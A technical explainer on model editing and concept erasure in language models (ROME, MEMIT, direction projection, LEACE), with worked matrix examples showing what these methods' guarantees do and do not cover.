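# Can one-shot weight edits to AI models offer verifiable guarantees that gradient fine-tuning cannot?

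## What are one-shot weight edits, and what counts as a guarantee?

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Developers often want to change a model after training, for instance to correct an outdated fact or make abusive replies rarer. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce an error measured on that data. The gradient is the list of slopes that show how the error responds to each weight. In a one-shot edit, the developer measures some quantities inside the model, uses a formula to compute a change to the weights from them, and adds that change once.

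For some one-shot edits, which are computed from a formula, we can prove that a layer no longer produces a certain signal, or that it treats a chosen set of inputs exactly as before. Ordinary fine-tuning comes with no such proof, but the formula is mostly not the reason for this difference. After some definitions, a problem with two unknowns will show why.

### Matrices, streams and directions

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as a fixed code for the token, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers bring in information from the vectors of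 other tokens. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward layers) process each token's vector on its own. If h is the stream before a pair of such layers, a the attention layer's contribution and m the MLP's, then afterwards the stream is

h′ = h + a + m.

What one layer adds remains unless a later layer adds its negative. A later layer can also add back what an edit removed from an earlier one.

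A layer's weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The map is linear, so adding a change Δ to the matrix alters its output by exactly Δx for any x. Most of the theorems about one-shot edits rest on this fact. It holds only within a single matrix, because between matrices a transformer applies non-linear functions and rescales its vectors (layer normalisation). Elhage and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their analysis and mostly study toy models without MLP layers, so they describe a simpler system than a working model.

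Editors usually target the second of an MLP layer's two matrices. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that these layers work like a lookup table, in which patterns in the text act as keys and each key retrieves a value. ROME, the rank-one editor that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), adapts this idea by treating the whole matrix W as the memory. The key k is the matrix's input vector at the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle". The value v = Wk is the matrix's output, which later layers use to produce "Seattle". An edit changes the fact by making the same key return a different value.

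A direction is a unit vector u in the model's internal space, taken to stand for some feature such as toxicity. The projection of x onto u is the dot product uᵀx, the amount of x that lies along u. Subtracting that part leaves (I − uuᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix. If a weight matrix is multiplied on the left by I − uuᵀ, its output has no component along u for any input. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do this with several toxicity directions at once, which they extract from pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompts. The whole edit is analytic. But the algebra holds whether or not u has much to do with toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues call treating concepts as directions an idealisation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats features as hypotheses about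 the variables a model uses.

### One problem, solved twice

Take a matrix with two inputs and a single output. It has two preserved keys, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), whose outputs ought to stay where they are, and one new key, k = (1, 1), whose output ought to rise by 3. A change Δ = (a, b) moves the output for p by a, the output for q by b, and the output for k by a + b. No choice of a and b satisfies all three wishes, so the natural thing is to minimise the total squared error:

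L(a, b) = (a + b − 3)² + a² + b².

The formula route sets both slopes to zero, which gives 4a + 2b = 6 and 2a + 4b = 6, so a = b = 1. The new output rises by 2 instead of the desired 3, and each output meant to be preserved changes by 1.

Gradient descent instead starts from a = b = 0 and takes small steps downhill. With a step size of 0.1, both numbers go to 0.6, then 0.84, then 0.936, and reach 0.9999 after ten steps. The answer is the same because L is convex, and its graph is a bowl with one lowest point. Gradient descent reaches that point from any starting position if the step size is below one third.

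Real editors solve this problem with thousands of dimensions. MEMIT, the successor to ROME from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), computes

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R is the shortfall between the wanted values and the current ones, and C₀ summarises the keys to preserve. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives an edit to image generators from the same kind of least-squares problem. The minimum is unique when the matrix inside the brackets is positive definite, as *ManiEdit* (2026) shows for its own variant. In practice that requires enough independent keys. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, put the number at 6,400 for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and editors sample far more than that. With fewer, several changes can tie for the minimum, and gradient descent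 ends at one or another depending on where it starts.

One-shot weight edits and gradient fine-tuning are more closely related than they may seem. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) points out that the closed-form update is a gradient step multiplied by an inverse matrix. For one example, the gradient of the squared error in a linear layer is a column of errors times a row of inputs, which is the form of a rank-one update.

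Anyone can verify that the change (1, 1) minimises L by putting the numbers into the slope equations, regardless of how the pair was found. The formula gives the answer in a known number of operations, but the guarantee that it is a minimum comes from convexity. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't a convex problem, since it usually adjusts many matrices at once through all the non-linear parts between them. Proofs are still possible in principle, and certified training provides them for gradient-trained networks.

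Minimising the disturbance to preserved keys is also a weaker guarantee than bounding it. In the example, even the best possible change disturbs both preserved keys. Gupta and colleagues show that ROME and MEMIT both aim to store the new information and keep the old, but differ in how strictly they enforce the first aim. MEMIT compromises between the two, which gives a = b = 1. ROME requires the full rise of 3 and then minimises the drift, which gives a = b = 1.5. If the developer had listed only p as worth preserving, a = 0, b = 3 would meet every requirement exactly, because the new key would get its full rise and the output for p would not move. But the output for q would move by 3, more than under either of the other solutions. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) look for changes of this kind, orthogonal to every preserved key, so the value of the resulting theorem depends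 heavily on which keys are listed.

### Where the target value comes from

The example took the desired rise of 3 as given. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead requires a whole vector v* that makes the later layers produce "Paris", and no formula supplies one. ROME finds v* by gradient descent. It freezes the weights, treats the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token as a free vector, and adjusts that vector until the model predicts the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The search takes at most 20 steps of Adam, a standard variety of gradient descent. The formula then writes v* into the matrix. MEMIT and AlphaEdit work the same way (AlphaEdit takes 20 or 25 steps), and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the target search this way.

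These methods remain one-shot edits in the sense used here, because the gradient steps move a vector and leave the model's weights alone. But "one-shot" should not suggest speed. For 10,000 edits *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports 7.44 hours for MEMIT and 12.29 for ROME, against about 29 minutes for fine-tuning. (MEMIT's code ran the target searches one after another, and they could run in parallel.)

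The proof covers only the formula, not the search for v* that precedes it. The developer knows that v* produces the right answer only from running the model with v* in place. The formula is not guaranteed to deliver v* either. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) proves that a MEMIT-style edit of a single fact realises only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the planned change, where ρ measures how strongly the new key interacts with the preservation terms. In the example above, ρ is 2, so the rise is 2 out of 3. Among real edit requests from a standard question-answering set, ρ at the 95th percentile was 48.9 times ρ at the 5th, so some edits are much weaker than others. *LoCA* (2026), which presents a related method that tunes a model through a series of local formulas, is unusually clear about the limits of its proof. It proves that each local solution is the unique minimiser, but states that the solution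 may miss its target and that the theorem does not guarantee progress of the procedure as a whole.

Some editing methods no longer use the formula. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the weight change by gradient descent through the complete model, and builds the preservation constraint into how the change is parameterized, so that the constraint applies at every step. We would expect this to be possible if the property depends on the change and not on how it was found.

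### Four questions to put to a guarantee

A usable guarantee must specify the quantity it bounds, the inputs and version of the weights it covers, and the assumptions it depends on. Without these details, no one can check the claim that an edit is "provably safe".

These questions have narrow answers for ROME's central equation, in which the edited matrix maps k* to v*. The quantity is the difference between the matrix's output and v*, and the equation sets it to zero. The input is the single vector k*. ROME computes k* as an average over several texts that end in the subject's name, so there may well be no actual prompt that produces exactly this vector. The version is the matrix right after the edit, before any further edits. The assumptions are exact arithmetic and an invertible matrix C, which ROME estimates from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text. Meng and colleagues also derive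 that the edit disturbs the old memories as little as possible, but for this they assume that the original matrix was already the best least-squares fit to its old keys and values, which it was not trained to be.

The main question about AlphaEdit's guarantee is which inputs it covers. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, note that the guarantee is local to one fixed sample of preserved keys and assumes the key has been identified correctly.

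Other theorems do not involve inputs. Liu, Liu and colleagues bound the overall size (the Frobenius norm) of a weight matrix after a long run of edits, assuming keys and residuals of limited size and a well-conditioned key matrix. This does not limit what the model forgets, because rotating a matrix leaves its norm unchanged but alters nearly every output. The claim in their abstract that the bound guarantees the model's pretrained knowledge stays intact is therefore too strong. The bound is still useful because it rules out runaway growth, a plausible cause of collapse.

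### Theorems, checks and tests

Three sorts of evidence go by the name of guarantee, and they differ in when they become available and in what they can exclude.

A theorem is available before the change. One knows in advance that (I − uuᵀ)W will write nothing along u, for every W.

A check needs the finished weights. One check multiplies uᵀ by the delivered matrix and looks for zeros. Another multiplies the weight change by the preserved keys to measure leakage, which is the change in outputs that should have stayed the same. Neither depends on how the weights were produced, so a fine-tuned matrix can pass too. A check also catches errors that a theorem's assumptions exclude. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that their one-at-a-time update matches a joint solution of all the edits, but add that rounding errors can accumulate and make the two differ. Gupta and colleagues extend ROME's exact equality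 to batches of facts, find that one of the matrices they must invert is often numerically unstable, and stabilise it by adding 0.1 along its diagonal. With that addition, the new keys no longer return exactly their target values, so the theorem describes the code only approximately.

A test runs the model on sample prompts and counts how often it succeeds. Editing research has three standard measures: efficacy (whether the edit works on its own prompt), paraphrase success (whether it works on rewordings) and specificity (whether related but different prompts keep their answers). After MEMIT had written 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, it scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity for the unedited model. Fine-tuning scored 99.4%, 77.0% and 46.9%, and the resulting model produced badly repetitive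 text. On these measures, an edit succeeds if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one. Such figures are good evidence about prompts like those in the sample, but they cannot rule out failure on any particular prompt outside it, as people tend to expect a "guarantee" to do.

### How far up a claim reaches

The first of the four questions, which quantity, has answers at five levels. In order of increasing reach, a claim can concern:

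1. The weights themselves: this matrix has no component along u.
2. One layer's output: for these keys, the matrix returns what it returned before.
3. The distribution of internal representations, that is, the whole spread of vectors that arise as the model processes many texts. Concept erasure works here; it aims to leave vectors from which no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess does.
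4. The model's answers to prompts.
5. Its answers after further changes, such as another edit or a round of fine-tuning.

A guarantee about one layer's weights carries over directly to that layer's output, because the layer's last operation is linear, so if uᵀW is zero, then uᵀWx is zero for every x. Each later step needs its own argument, because other layers write to the same stream and can restore what one layer has stopped writing, and because signals change along the way. Chen and colleagues measured this change for AlphaEdit on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, spreading each edit over five layers. About a third of the intended change was missing at the last of these layers, partly because each layer's formula produced only part of its share and partly because the layers in between weakened and distorted the signal. The signal must still pass through all the remaining layers before it affects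 the model's answer.

The last step is different because the weights are no longer the ones the proof was about. Unless the theorem already covers the later change, someone has to repeat the check on the new weights.

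## What can be proved when an edit removes or adds one direction?

Let r be a unit vector that represents toxicity, and let W be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, such as the second matrix of an MLP layer. A removal edit stops W from writing along r. An additive edit increases or decreases how much W writes along r. Both edits have short proofs that hold for every input to W.

### Removing a direction

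The removal edit replaces W with

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W.

Multiplying the new output by rᵀ shows how much of it lies along r. Since r has length one, rᵀr = 1, so

rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − (rᵀr)(rᵀWx) = 0

for every x. If s is any direction orthogonal to r, then sᵀr = 0, the subtracted term vanishes, and sᵀW′x = sᵀWx. The output along r goes to zero and the rest stays as it was.

Take W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]], written row by row, and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then rᵀW = (2, 3), and subtracting r times this row gives

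W′ = [[2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.8], [1 − 1.6, 3 − 2.4]] = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]].

The first column of W′ has a projection of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 on r. The second column is the negative of the first, so its projection is also 0. For the orthogonal direction s = (−0.8, 0.6), both sᵀW and sᵀW′ equal (−1, 1). Before the edit, the input x = (1, 2) gives the output (4, 7), with a projection of 8 on r and 1 on s. After the edit, the same input gives (−0.8, 0.6), with a projection of 0 on r and 1 on s.

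The two properties determine W′, so a fine-tuning run that achieved both would have to end at this matrix. The edit is also the smallest change (by the sum of squared entries) that removes r, because any such change has to cancel the row (2, 3) and this one changes nothing else.

The theorem guarantees a projection of zero on r, which is not always lower than the original. For x = (1, −1), the original projection is −1, so the layer was counteracting toxicity on this input, and the edit stops that too. Layers sometimes cancel one another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a few late blocks in Llama and Qwen models neutralise extreme values from early blocks by writing values of the same size and opposite sign. Those values have no known connection to toxicity, but if a layer cancelled toxicity in this way, removing r from that layer alone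 could make the model more toxic.

An edit can remove several directions at once by replacing r rᵀ with the sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ over mutually orthogonal unit vectors vᵢ. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this edit and also shows why a projection is better than deleting individual columns. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix. When Duan and colleagues silenced the 500 most toxic columns, toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, and they conclude that the remaining columns can combine into toxic output. After a projection, no column has a component along a removed direction, so no combination of columns has one either.

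### Adding a direction

The additive edit is

W′ = W + α r wᵀ,

where w is a vector in the matrix's input space and α sets the strength. The new output is Wx + α(w·x)r, so the projection on r changes by exactly α(w·x), and nothing orthogonal to r changes. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, which bounds the change:

|α(w·x)| ≤ |α| ‖w‖ ‖x‖.

With α = 0.1, ‖w‖ = 5 and ‖x‖ at most 2, the projection moves by at most 1.

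This bounds the size of the push but not its sign. If w = (3, 4), the input (1.2, 1.6) gets a push of +1, (1.6, −1.2) gets none, and (−1.2, −1.6) gets −1, though all three have length 2. A developer who chose a negative α to reduce toxicity would increase it on the third input. A limit on ‖x‖ can't rule this out, because it allows −x whenever it allows x. The developer would have to show that w·x is positive for every input that can occur.

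Much therefore depends on w. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) use the average of the rows of W as w, in a method they call rank-one safety injection (ROSI). They describe the result as a small, consistent push, and argue for it by considering an average input. But with this choice, w·x is the average coordinate of the original output Wx. In the example, w = (1.5, 2), so x = (1, 2) gives 5.5, the mean of 4 and 7, while x = (1, −1) gives −0.5. The algebra does not connect that average with toxicity or with r. The push may well be consistent in a real model, but only measurement can establish that.

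In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derive their edit from stated requirements. They first prove that a rank-one edit leaves everything orthogonal to r unchanged for all inputs only if its column lies along r. (Any input that triggers the edit moves the output along the column, so the column can have no part orthogonal to r.) For the row they choose the direction of Wᵀr, which makes the push strongest on inputs where the matrix already writes most strongly along r, whether positively or negatively. Setting w to exactly Wᵀr multiplies the projection along r by (1 + α), so α = −1 removes it and α = 0.1 amplifies it by a tenth. The sign of the push still varies with the input, since amplification makes negative projections more negative. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that scaling also cannot introduce a feature that the layer was not writing at all.

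To push every input by the same amount, a weight edit must change a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output. Researchers often get this effect by adding a "steering vector" to the stream while the model runs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats this as a change of bias, whereas *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* holds that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. The two agree if "weights" means the matrix alone, because a matrix sends the zero vector to zero and so cannot add the same nonzero vector for every input. Changing the bias by c r raises the projection by exactly c on every input, so the sign of the change is certain. This guarantee is stronger than any that the additive matrix edit offers, but harmless inputs get the same push as the rest. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) fits both kinds of change and finds support for the view that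 the matrix part refines a fixed push according to the input.

### Where the bound on the input comes from

The bound above assumed that x is no longer than 2. In a transformer, the normalisation layers impose such a limit. RMSNorm, the usual kind in recent models, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. So (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become √2 × (0.6, 0.8), which has length √2. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, show that this turns the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid with semi-axes √d|γᵢ|, so no output can be longer than √d times the largest |γᵢ|. In two dimensions, the limit is 2 if the largest |γᵢ| is √2.

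The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean. In *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, Riechers (2024) finds that the vector's length is at most √d before the gain is applied, and usually just below that because of a small constant in the denominator. LayerNorm then adds a learned bias, so the bound must also include the bias's length.

These limits apply to vectors entering a layer's first matrices, but the edits change its last matrix. In an attention layer, each head outputs a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs. Averaging cannot lengthen vectors, so the output is at most σ√d long, where σ is the largest factor by which the head's value matrix can stretch a vector (with any gain folded into the matrix). The MLP layers of Llama and similar models compute two transformed copies of the input, pass one through a non-linear function, and multiply the two entry by entry.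 The limit is then the product of two stretch factors and d. For d = 4,096, this limit includes a factor of 4,096, compared with 64 for attention. Such growth also occurs in practice. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace their extreme values to MLP layers that act as quadratic amplifiers for a few tokens.

This bound covers every input, but it can be very loose. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation and combined limits for all the components to bound how much a change in the input can alter the output. A transformer with 145 million weights matched ordinary accuracy only when this bound reached 10²⁶⁴, yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. A bound for one layer of a normalised model does not compound in this way, because each normalisation resets the norm to √d. Measuring the largest ‖x‖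 on sample texts gives a much tighter figure for those texts, but no guarantee for others.

### What else writes along r

The proofs so far cover one matrix, but the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all the layers before that point. If every term in the sum has zero projection on r, so does the stream, at every layer and for every text. To guarantee this, the developer has to project r out of the embedding table, every attention output matrix, every second MLP matrix, and every bias that a layer adds to its output.

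A bias can add r back to the output, which is easy to forget. If the layer in the example adds b = (0.5, 0.5) after multiplying by W′, its output has a projection of 0.7 on r for every input. Replacing b with (I − r rᵀ)b = (0.08, −0.06) makes that projection zero.

Most published edits change only some of the matrices on the full list. Uppaal and colleagues edit only the MLP matrices, starting from a middle layer (the 11th in GPT-2, the 15th in Mistral), and estimate separate toxic directions for each layer. Duan and colleagues use one set of directions across layers, but also leave the attention matrices and embeddings unchanged.

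Some designs also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. The normalisation gains then act after the edit, and unequal gains can reintroduce a component along r. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8), the edited output (−0.8, 0.6) has no component along r, but gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (−0.8, 1.2), which has a component of 0.48. In such a model, r has to be projected out after the gains are applied.

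Even a completely clean stream passes through non-linear steps, and orthogonal components are guaranteed to stay the same only until the next normalisation. Suppose for simplicity that the output (4, 7) were the whole stream. RMSNorm would turn its projections of 8 on r and 1 on s into about 1.40 and 0.18. After the removal, it would turn projections of 0 and 1 into 0 and about 1.41, so the component along s, which the edit did not change, would reach the next layer about eight times as large. In a real model, the rest of the stream dampens this effect by an amount that depends on the text.

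### Rounding

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but models often store their weights in formats such as bfloat16, which keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. In bfloat16, 0.8 becomes 0.80078125 and 0.6 becomes 0.6015625. With these values in W′, the first column's projection on r is about −0.0008 instead of zero, which is negligible next to the original projections of 2 and 3. On a coarser grid with steps of 0.25, like those used to compress models, the entries become 0.75 and 0.5, and the leftover projection grows to 0.05. If no entry is off by more than e, the leftover in a column is at most e√d, so the theorem still gives a bound, but it is no longer zero.

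Rounding can affect additive edits more, even erasing them entirely. With w = (3, 4) and α = 0.001, the edit changes each entry of W by between 0.0018 and 0.0032. All four changes are less than half the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values at the size of W's entries, so the stored matrix is identical to the original.

### Whether r stands for toxicity

Duan and colleagues tested two edits to an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model that satisfy the removal theorem equally well. Projecting out the directions they identified as toxic lowered the toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253. As a control, they projected out the same number of random directions, which left the score at 0.462 and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

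Developers estimate r from samples, and some of the error is open to analysis. Uppaal and colleagues assume that the internal vectors for a toxic text and its harmless counterpart share a context part and differ by a toxic part plus noise. Under that assumption they bound the distance between the estimated projection matrix P and the true one P\*:

‖P − P\*‖ ≤ C‖G‖/σₖ,

where G is the noise, σₖ the strength of the weakest of the k toxic components, and C a constant. This combines neatly with the removal theorem. If t is a true toxic direction, then tᵀ = tᵀP\*, so the projection of the edited output on t is

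tᵀ(I − P)Wx = tᵀ(P\* − P)Wx ≤ ‖P − P\*‖ ‖Wx‖.

For a single direction, ‖P − P\*‖ is the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. Even when the cosine of that angle is 0.9, the sine is 0.44, so up to 44% of the output's length can remain along t. The bound is also hard to use as a certificate, because nobody observes the noise or the true toxic component separately.

The estimates vary in quality. Duan and colleagues extracted the top direction at each layer of a small Qwen3 model from 500 pairs of texts and looked up which words it favoured. These were obscenities at layers 7, 21 and 22, but unrelated fragments such as "ratified" and "Broadcasting" at layers 0, 12 and 27. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the sample prompts for the same target behaviours. The seven ways produced distinct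 directions that worked about equally well on average, which makes it doubtful that there is one true r. Braun also cites earlier findings that adding the same vector has no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

An estimate of the directions to remove can also include too much. Uppaal and colleagues first subtract a direction associated with very common words. When they skipped this step, the edited GPT-2 produced nonsense. This happened because the theorem protects only what is orthogonal to the removed directions, and ordinary grammar was no longer orthogonal to them.

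## What does removing a concept from a model's internal representations certify?

A proof that a layer no longer writes along a direction doesn't show that it was the right direction. Concept erasure starts instead from labelled examples. The developer collects a model's internal vectors from many texts, labels each one (toxic or harmless, say), and looks for a small change to the vectors after which no classifier of a stated kind can predict the label. *LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest theorem of this sort, which covers linear classifiers.

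### Linear guardedness

Let x be an internal vector and z its label. A linear predictor computes scores b + Ax, and a loss function turns each score into a penalty. The vectors linearly guard the label if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which ignores x. A loss is convex if its penalty at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

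Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

1. Every class has the same mean vector.
2. Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with the label.
3. Every linear score has the same average in every class.

So anyone who has the labelled vectors can check guardedness by comparing class means.

The proof that equal means are enough takes one line. Let m be the common mean. Then

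E[L(b + Ax, z)] ≥ E[L(b + A·E[x|z], z)] = E[L(b + Am, z)].

By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average score. Because the predictor is linear, that average score is the score of the class mean. When every class mean equals m, the linear predictor therefore cannot have a lower loss than the constant guess b + Am. Conversely, suppose the means differ, and start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to A is then proportional to the gap between one class's mean and the mean of the rest, so a small change to A lowers the loss.

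### Whitening, projecting, unwhitening

Write c for the covariance between x and the label, which for two classes points along the difference between their means. A map Px + b guards the label exactly when Pc = 0. Projecting out a unit vector along c, as in the removal edit of the previous section, satisfies this, and so do many other maps. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. It works in steps:

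1. Subtract the overall mean μ and whiten, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the data have the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the part of the whitened vector that lies along the whitened c.
3. Unwhiten that part and subtract it from the original x.

With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

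Belrose and colleagues give a four-point example. The positive class has the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the negative class has (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so c points along the second coordinate. Plain projection sets that coordinate to zero, which moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, for an average squared distance of 2. The formula gives r(x) = (x₁, x₁), which replaces the second coordinate with the first. This moves every point by 1, for an average squared distance of 1. The average squared distance is smaller because the first coordinate is unrelated to the label but helps to predict the second coordinate.

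*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two maps coincide when the data have zero mean and are already white. Otherwise LEACE is an oblique projection and can make vectors longer. For example, it can send (1, 0) to (1, 1). In early experiments by Belrose and colleagues, vectors grew so much at certain layers that the models no longer produced valid numbers. They fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with the plain projection. Any such blend still guards the label, because both matrices send c to zero.

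### When the map fits into the weights

LEACE is defined on vectors, but it can often become a weight edit. If the next operation is a matrix V with bias a, then

V(Px + b) + a = (VP)x + (Vb + a),

so the developer can replace V with VP, adjust the bias, and discard the eraser. A model without biases needs one added. The same works backwards for a matrix that produces x, which is replaced by P times itself. Both require that nothing non-linear stands between the eraser and the matrix.

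Belrose and colleagues place their erasers at the input of each transformer block, immediately after normalisation. The vector then goes straight into weight matrices, so the eraser can be merged into them, provided that every matrix that reads the vector is edited. An eraser placed before the normalisation could not be merged this way, because normalisation is not linear. At this position, the eraser changes only the copy that the block reads. The residual stream still carries the concept to the next block, which needs its own eraser.

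### A guarantee about averages

The removal theorem in the previous section holds for every input, and so does part of LEACE's guarantee. In the four-point example, every erased vector has two equal coordinates, whatever the input. But the claim that these vectors carry no linear information about the label depends on averages over a particular distribution.

Suppose the map stays the same but the points occur with different frequencies, so that new texts produce only (1, 2) from the positive class and (−1, −2) from the negative. This changes the class means without changing any individual vector. The map sends the two points to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the sign of either coordinate now reveals the label.

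The distribution also depends on the rest of the model. Erasing a concept at one layer changes the vectors that reach later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the original model may fail when they run together. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit them from the first layer to the last. When they erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in this way from the input to every layer of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the model had evidently been relying on the part-of-speech information.

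### What equal means leave behind

Let class A consist of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the vectors already linearly guard the label and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every vector in A and −1 for every vector in B. A transformer can compute this product exactly with two hidden units in a Llama-style MLP layer, which multiplies activations entry by entry.

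Even a linear rule can do better here than "guarded" suggests. The rule "A if x₁ + x₂ > 1" is right about three of the four points. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) also draws this distinction. The hinge loss, for example, is zero when the score is at least 1 on the correct side, and grows by one for each unit the score falls short. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 has no loss on three points and a loss of 4 on (−1, −1), so its average loss is 1, the same as for a constant score of 0.

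A linear classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even when no linear predictor improves on the loss of a constant guess. Suppose that 99 of every 100 members of class A have the value 1 and the last has −99, while class B has the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, but the sign of the value identifies the class 99% of the time. In terms of accuracy, equal means rule out only perfect linear separation.

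Real representations contain a lot of this non-linear information. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models on photographs of faces, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They scored attackers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the pairs, a linear attacker scored 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, while a small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

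### Linear classifiers with several classes

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a linear classifier trained on erased vectors for another task, such as guessing a person's profession, may still reveal the concept, depending on how many classes it has. If it has two, the paper proves that its decisions reveal no more about the concept than the guardedness condition already allows. That condition is stricter than equal means, however, because it counts hard decisions. The four points above would fail it, since a linear rule classifies three of them correctly.

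A classifier with more classes can recover the concept even from a guarded representation. Suppose a classifier has four classes with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and chooses the class with the highest score. Each score is linear, but choosing the highest is not, and the choice identifies the quadrant the point lies in. If points with concept value A lie in quadrants one and three, and points with value B lie in two and four, the classifier's choice reveals the concept. The last layer of a language model is also a linear map followed by a choice among many options.

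Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies. They took vectors from BERT, an older language model, and applied an eraser trained by gradient descent to hide gender. Linear models then predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. But when a classifier with four to eight classes was trained to reveal gender through its predictions, those predictions revealed it almost completely. This shows that such classifiers exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. In the two-class experiments, classifiers trained to predict professions leaked much less about gender than those trained to leak it.

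### Leakage within subgroups

Equal means over a whole population do not imply equal means within each part of it. He et al. prove the stronger result that if the concept is associated with a task, and the erased vectors still carry a linear signal about the task, then the concept must remain linearly detectable among examples with the same task label.

The main case uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear score that averaged 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the others, regardless of tubes, would therefore average 0.88 for images with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. Guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so a useful score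 has to cancel the difference by treating patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube, and this different treatment reveals the tube's presence.

A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. The table shows its results on other patients. He and colleagues also tried a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of across the whole population.

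| AUROC on new patients | Before erasure | LEACE | Within-diagnosis variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding tubes within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

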